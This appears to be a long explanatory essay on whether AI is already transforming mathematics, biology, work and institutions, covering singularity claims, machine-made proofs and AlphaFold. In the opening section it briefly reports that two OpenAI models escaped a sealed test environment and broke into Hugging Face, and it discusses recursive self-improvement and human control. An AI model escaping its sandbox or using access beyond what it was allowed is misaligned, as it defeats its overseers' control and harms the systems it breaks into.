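# Is AI already transforming science, work and institutions unevenly?

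## The claim that the singularity has begun

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technical progress speeds itself up until people can no longer control or predict the changes. For decades, mainly futurists and science fiction writers discussed the idea. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies began to say publicly that the transition had started or was near, and in August Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected their statements. The most prominent speakers were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and started the AI company xAI; Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and was its chief executive when he spoke.

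Musk was the first to make the claim, saying on the *Moonshots* podcast in early January that "we have entered the technological singularity". He compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return. LaPresse (2026) linked the remark to the closing of a $20 billion funding round for xAI. By the end of the month he had softened the claim to "just the very early stages of the singularity", in a reaction to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another (Fortune, 2026). In July he returned to the stronger version. On 22 November, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, he posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. His record of predictions makes the claim less credible. Electrek (2026)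 recalls that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, by 2025, and that he moved the date to 2026 when 2025 passed without it.

Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July, according to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), an essay that rejects the claim. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman had used the word before, in a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity", but Fortune (2025) noted that he was not yet describing fully automated self-improvement. On 1 December 2026, he told an Amazon Web Services conference that progress had sped up during the year and would speed up again in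 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

Hassabis made a weaker claim when he closed Google's I/O conference on 19 May with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview with Albergotti (2026), *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he explained that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in": agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) were starting to work, coding was starting to work properly, and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. A month later, at an event that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported, he predicted that in ten years people would look back and realise that this period had been the foothills.

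### What the word means

Much of the disagreement over these statements comes from the definition of "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the term, and he tries several definitions himself. The oldest is from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the term "singularity" popular, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Marcus finds neither condition met. He also doesn't accept that AI has escaped human control, since people can still switch it off. He does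 allow that Hassabis's "foothills" is the safer wording.

The Hugging Face attack is a fair test of the control condition because it looked to many people like the singularity. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, says that escaping the sandbox was only part of what a singularity would involve. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had assigned, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Altman uses the term more loosely than Kurzweil does, to describe a transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that every new capability can then count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is hard to see what evidence would count against such a claim.

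The economist William Nordhaus uses the narrower term "economic singularity" for a state in which improvements in information technology make economic growth keep accelerating. An economy whose growth rate jumped to 5% a year and stayed there would not qualify. The definition does not require a superhuman mind or a loss of control, and economists can use ordinary statistics to test whether it has been met.

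### Three claims that travel together

Someone who says that the singularity has begun may mean that AI capability is growing fast, that its effects are already large but uneven, or that gains in capability now produce further gains. One of these can be true without the others. A laboratory can double its models' capabilities several times in a year while most offices work as they did before, and a technology can transform an economy without improving itself, as the electric motor did. Only the third meaning fits the definition of a singularity, and it is the hardest to establish.

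Public statements tend to blur these claims. Hassabis's examples in May support the claim about capability and, at most, the beginnings of an effect. Axios reported in August that the industry had yet to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) declared on 27 November that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but in the same sentence left the agenda and the initial strategies to human researchers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more cautious. According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, he wrote that people could hardly keep control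 of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which he treated as something the industry could still decide to avoid. The most direct evidence of a loop so far is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models now improve at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

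The claim about capability has stronger support. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, one week would become about ten within a year. However, METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. The November update adds much longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting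 harder to measure". Also in November, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on real internal work show far shorter horizons, and that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Both findings can be true, because automatic scoring favours tidy tasks.

### AI as normal technology

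The best-known alternative to the singularity is a theory of how technologies spread. In April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), proposed treating AI like other general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The word "normal" is misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet, which both transformed the world. They argue that a better model changes society through a long chain of steps, each with its own limit on how fast it can happen.

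They divide the chain into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on the model is an innovation, and diffusion happens when large numbers of firms adopt the tool. Diffusion has two parts, an early period in which individuals work out what a tool is good for, and a slower one in which organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give a way to measure each stage and list what holds it back.

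| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool improves work | The last mile from model to product; capability without reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
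| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

METR's horizon belongs in the top row. A steep curve there is compatible with almost any curve at the bottom.

Factory electrification is the standard example of the delay. Narayanan explained in a conversation published by O'Reilly that steam-driven factories ran on large central power plants, and that early attempts to replace steam with electricity brought little advantage. According to online notes on the debate that share the title of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, inventors had electric motors in the 1880s, but factory productivity did not gain until the 1920s because owners first had to redesign the buildings around the new way of producing. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, looks further back, to writing and the printing press, and finds no strict singularity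 in history, only rapid shifts that institutions eventually absorbed. He still counts a singularity among AI's possible extreme outcomes. These precedents are useful but limited, because none of those technologies could help to design its successor.

The main reply to the electricity comparison is that AI is software. Nobody has to rebuild a factory to receive a new model, which can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. An agent can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the code that connects it to a company's records. Electricity's forty-year delay, which was caused by the need to change buildings and wiring, may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

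Narayanan and Kapoor answer about half of this claim in a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They concede that deployment is now instantaneous, which makes AI feel different from the personal computer or the internet. But they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI put its "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to speed up steps that aren't holding work back. Earlier software has already accelerated much of what AI is good at, so regulation or other outside constraints tend to cause the bottlenecks that remain. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

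They leave the half about adoption by agents mostly open, and they were writing before the agents of 2026 existed. Business Standard reported that in December 2026 OpenAI and AWS announced a joint service that sends their engineers into customers' environments to put AI into production. This slightly supports their side, because few customers would buy the service if the models could install themselves.

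The camps disagree more deeply about self-improvement. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, presents the case against seeing AI as a normal technology by noting that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He also finds much in favour of the normal view, since in May US growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and radiologists' jobs and pay were still rising. These statistics are weaker evidence than they look, because they would be the same if an acceleration had so far stayed inside a few laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so better technical design cannot remove them. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

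Their guide also contains a warning that sympathisers tend to miss. Interest in the original essay rose after many people found GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, and they called this a mistake. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is a test of their view. That position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about use and results can refute it, and the same is true of Altman's. They have announced plans to gather such evidence, including an early-warning system that would detect when agents cross thresholds for real-world impact, and a book due in 2027. When METR added open-ended tasks in November, Kapoor welcomed the change and said that the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

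*We Must Act Now* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, announced a statement of 13 July 2026 that falls between the two camps. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and that "AI may give us only a few years". He is much closer to Altman on speed than to Narayanan, who wrote "over decades" in his slides. The announcement makes almost no claim about what has already happened. It describes what AI "could" or "may" do, the laureate Michael Spence stressed uncertainty about both the size and the timing of the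 change, and Cunningham, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to driving in fog. These warnings are enough to justify preparation, but citing the sixteen laureates as saying that the transformation has begun would misrepresent them.

### Four kinds of unevenness

If AI's effects are already large in some areas and hardly visible in others, it matters which areas. The effects differ across tasks, fields, firms or workers, and countries.

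Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk in November, "We have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving," according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). A level-5 car drives itself anywhere and in all conditions, and LeCun noted that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Other users objected that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, which is true but doesn't fully address his point. METR found a similar gap in AI research. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

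Part of the difference between fields comes from how AI models are trained. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and software can verify a mathematical proof. Whether a research direction is promising can't be checked this way, or can be checked only years later. Mathematics and programming should therefore advance first, while fields that depend on slow experiments or contested judgment should lag well behind.

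Firms and workers differ in how much they use the AI already available. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it figured in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, for an estimated gain in labour productivity (output per hour worked) of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those figures predate the agents of 2026 and are surely too low today, but the gap between having a tool and reorganising work around it is likely to last.

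The argument about countries is still largely conditional. The usage figures above cover only the United States, and quick access to a chatbot in a poorer country would not show that its firms or hospitals had changed how they work. Thompson describes a sharper version of the worry, in which the first country to cross the self-improvement threshold might gain a lasting lead in wealth and power. That lead would come from building the systems, and wider adoption elsewhere would not necessarily close the gap.

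## Machine-made proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians accept a statement as true once someone has proved it, and for centuries the only way to check a proof was for experts to read it. In 2026 AI systems began to prove research-level statements faster than experts could read the proofs. As recently as October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant that he personally did not know of a solution. By February 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), a challenge called First Proof was giving entrants a week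 to have their models solve ten research-level questions. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with new results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Finding all the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The result that made the subject front-page news came a month later and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft, weather and blood flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

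$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths motion out) and $f$ an outside force such as stirring. The term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. Because it is quadratic in the velocity, small swirls can grow stronger.

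Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. The alternative is a "blowup", in which the speed becomes infinite within a finite time and the equations no longer fully describe the fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a weak, generalised sense, but nobody could show that they stay smooth. Mathematicians can mainly control the total energy, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that this control is too weak to stop a flow from squeezing into ever smaller, faster whirls. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official wording offers four ways to win. Statements A and B require a proof that smooth flows last forever, while C and D require an example of a breakdown and allow a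 smooth outside force.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem, which say that smooth solutions can break down (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound while its energy stays finite. The flow forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin.

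The hard part of constructing a blowup with a force in the equations is keeping that force smooth. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, insert it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force, but the force will then usually become infinite too. Two mathematicians who rewrote the proof for human readers explain how it keeps the force smooth in two stages. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs a flow that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks and speeds up, but solves the equations only approximately and leaves a large error. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) then adds rapid, localised pulses. The back-and-forth motion of a pulse largely averages out, but the quadratic term depends on products of velocities, which do not average to zero, so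 the pulses exert a net push that cancels the error. Further corrections leave a smooth force without stopping the velocity from becoming infinite.

### How OpenAI organised the run

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents worked in groups that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave the groups different versions of each problem. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth forever, while others looked for a flow that breaks down.

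They also set some easier problems, including the blowup question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it for a fluid with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

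The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). People chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and had the groups' ideas merged, so the agents did not work entirely on their own. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and noted that the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

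### What a Lean check guarantees

A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check that each step follows from the earlier ones. OpenAI's code passed this check. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his research, told NPR that his colleagues seemed to agree, on that basis, that the result was correct.

The check establishes that the statement at the top of the file is true. People still have to confirm that this statement expresses the intended problem, since a mistake in a definition could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. The check also doesn't cover the paper published alongside the code, which may contain a different argument.

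Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the true statement that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model found the right factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

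They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper deals with an operation $N^{-1}$ that reverses a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper claims

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},$$

which bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the result using four more derivatives of $F$. The Lean code needs five more, so it proves a weaker statement. For an estimate about pressure, the code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument. When the three asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes, so OpenAI could have caught this one cheaply before publication.

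None of this shows that the theorem is false or that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues claim neither. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation of mathematical texts is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can perform in every case. This result concerns the worst case and does not show that any particular translation is unfaithful, but it is a good reason to referee the paper separately from the code.

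### Whether it was the right problem

Few mathematicians doubt the theorem, but its formal acceptance is some way off. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. According to a later BBC report, relayed by UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, people had still not verified the proof as confidently as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November.

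The proof's importance is more disputed. Most experts had been studying fluids with no outside force, and Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the forced version a loophole. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told him that the Clay problem was settled but that the most important problem remained unsolved. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the forced approach, replies that every fluid we know of is under some external force. Gravity is one such force, but the force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived and unlike anything in nature. In mid-September three other mathematicians proved that the blowup disappears when the force is removed, so the method cannot be extended to the unforced problem without a new idea.

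Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have such an idea on 20 November, when they posted a 79-page paper on a blowup with no outside force. They did not release a numerical data file that a key step depends on, so outsiders could not fully check the result.

### The dispute over credit

The outside force is also central to the argument about credit. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working out how to build a force that triggers a blowup. Buckmaster and Alpöge took up their approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from language models. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, a major step towards Navier–Stokes. They published it on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of their progress and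 adopted their method. He also said that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

OpenAI denies using the pair's work and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of it before publication. It acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first. OpenAI initially said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts in Codex, where the pair had kept drafts, could not have influenced the system.

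The stronger denial rests on the company's own investigation. However, Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, although its Euler proof doesn't. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach first and the agents could read a copy of the internet. OpenAI says the rumour affected its choice of target. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) questions whether mathematicians can safely use an AI laboratory's tools on unpublished work, which is a reasonable concern even if no data leaked.

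On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and the mathematical community. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, said that the episode could have shown the power of collaboration but had instead become a "scrappy, messy battle". OpenAI responded ten days later with an independent advisory group of mathematicians, whose members include Martin Hairer, another signatory. The group helps with reviewing and publishing results but has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues them.

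### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, far less computation than the Navier–Stokes run.

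Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a repository figure that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with a formal proof. A company representative said about half were published without full verification. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

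On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the two related ones. It also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says an internal audit found the errors, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

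Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. At least one claim, a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis, no longer depends on its manuscript because it would follow from the full hypothesis proved in November.

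The way these proofs are written makes them slow to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other authors better than before. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and got the reply that the result was a serious hallucination. That reply is poor evidence against the proof, because GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the model that produced it, but the exchange suggests that a chatbot cannot replace a referee.

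The release is also a poor guide to how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, but a "family" can contain several results, and the company published only those it judged significant. Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. The research institute Epoch AI avoids this selection with FrontierMath Erdős, a test built from a fixed list of 68 open problems. Failures count, and each problem has a fixed budget, so a laboratory cannot raise its score by using more computation. The budget matters because the ten results in August cost about $200 each in tokens, while the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions. Even a fixed list has to be checked against the literature, as the false claim of October 2025 showed.

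### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematics suits the training method described earlier, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. It also suits how laboratories use the trained models. A group of agents can try thousands of flawed arguments, and Lean will reject them using little computing power. Nobody has to grow cells, recruit patients or wait for a harvest, so more computing power directly allows more attempts. Success is also unusually clear, because a formal proof of the right statement settles whether it is true.

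Many of the problems also had an existing programme of human research. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part of another Millennium problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. On this view the AI supplied labour the field had lacked. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the problem's second part, the "mass gap", and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". The second part would therefore be a useful test of whether models can also develop the research programme that a proof needs.

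### Correct proofs that few people understand

Once a computer can certify a proof, the slowest step is for people to understand it. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano complained that the 166-page paper did not separate the important parts from the routine ones, and said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He expected it to help the field after serious rewriting.

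The Riemann hypothesis, which describes how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution, is a more extreme case. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps in mathematics he had not mastered. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library, certified the statement and the proof the day after he released it. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, but mathematicians had hoped a proof would explain why it holds.

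| Result (2026) | Formal proof | Written account |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | Lean code that passes the check | 166 pages that experts find very hard to read; Lei and Ren's two-part rewriting |
| 722 manuscripts, October | About 42% of the main results | Very uneven |
| Yang–Mills existence, October | About 1 million lines; five physicists confirmed that the code addresses the right problem | 1,147 pages, still unpublished when the physicists gave their verdict |
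| Riemann hypothesis, November | About 17 million lines, certified within a day | A four-page note |

The physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at Chicago, concluded that having a proof is now different from understanding it. He still defended Alpöge's decision to publish, writing, "Now the work on RH can begin". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

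Their disagreement is partly about the purpose of famous problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* quotes Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, calling such problems "lighthouses" that attract researchers' efforts. He compares solving them to exercise, which loses its value if someone else does it. If he is right, a machine-made answer can remove a reason to develop new methods without providing any. But mathematicians can still study the answer and learn from it which direction was worth taking.

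Mathematicians have already begun to explain and extend OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Lei and Ren completed their account of it in November. They add a linear model that makes the core of the construction clearer, but claim no original mathematics. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (September 2026) uses OpenAI's theorem to prove something new. It takes a smooth flow, makes the fluid still in a small region and places a copy of OpenAI's blowup there, with a correction to the force. This shows that there is a force arbitrarily close to any smooth one that makes the flow break down, provided the distance between forces is measured loosely enough, but the result fails under a stricter measure.

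That argument uses only the statement of OpenAI's theorem, so it would work even if nobody understood the proof. Other uses depend on the ideas in the proof. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft, but a blowup that relies on a contrived force gives engineers little they can use. Witten likewise expects the Yang–Mills proof to change little about how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. So far, the documented uses are all within mathematics, mostly in papers about the same equations.

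## Biology and medicine, where experiments set the pace

Only an experiment can show whether an idea in biology is right, and experiments are slower than checking a mathematical proof by computer because cells, animals and patients take time to respond. The strongest evidence that AI can still change biology comes from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Its predictions have been available since 2021, long enough for economists to measure how researchers' work has changed.

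### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional structure. Its structure affects what it does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can cheaply work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the structure is much harder. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that determining a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In about half a century, researchers had determined some 130,000 unique structures, which covered less than 0.1% of known proteins.

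AlphaFold starts from the order of a protein's amino acids and compares it with related proteins in other organisms. Statistical patterns across these relatives indicate which amino acids probably lie close together in the folded chain, which rules out most possible shapes. Since 1994, organisers of a blind contest held every two years have scored predictions against unpublished experimental structures. They treat a prediction that scores 90 as being as accurate as an experimental structure. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 through 2016, but AlphaFold's second version averaged nearly 90 in 2020. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

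The third laureate, David Baker, worked on the reverse problem. Manyika (2026) describes in *Introductory Notes* how Baker's team starts with a target, such as a site on a virus, and uses an AI model to generate a protein that fits it. In laboratory tests, the share of designs that attached to their targets rose by orders of magnitude.

AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need to know its shape when a drug is attached. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of around 100 structures in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. Scientists therefore often use a prediction to decide which experiment to do. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known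 sperm protein led her team to suspect that recognition depended on three sperm proteins working together, and further experiments confirmed this.

### How research changed after 2021

Hill and Stein find no decline, up to early 2024, in the number of protein structures that biologists solved by experiment after AlphaFold's release, which suggests that it had not replaced laboratory work. Most of the structures that researchers submitted towards the end of that period came from data they had collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. But they changed their methods. In X-ray crystallography, the most common technique, scientists record how a protein crystal scatters X-rays and then work backwards to the protein's shape, which is easier if they start from a similar structure. Before AlphaFold, they were about 40 percentage points less likely to use this shortcut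 for proteins without a relative of known structure than for those with one. By the end of the period, AlphaFold's predictions had helped to cut the gap to less than 10 points.

Hill and Stein then measured the effect on other research, such as work on what proteins do and how they cause disease. Where someone had already solved a protein's structure, AlphaFold added little, so these proteins make a natural comparison group. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and estimated

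$$E[Y_{it}] = \exp(\alpha + \lambda U_i + \tau_t + \kappa_t U_i),$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the number of papers about protein $i$ in year $t$, leaving out papers that report its structure. $U_i$ equals 1 if nobody had solved the protein before AlphaFold and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall level, $\lambda$ captures the lasting gap between the two groups, and $\tau_t$ captures growth that they share. The effect of interest is $\kappa_t$, the extra growth for unsolved proteins. The exponential form compares percentage growth, which is necessary because the solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers.

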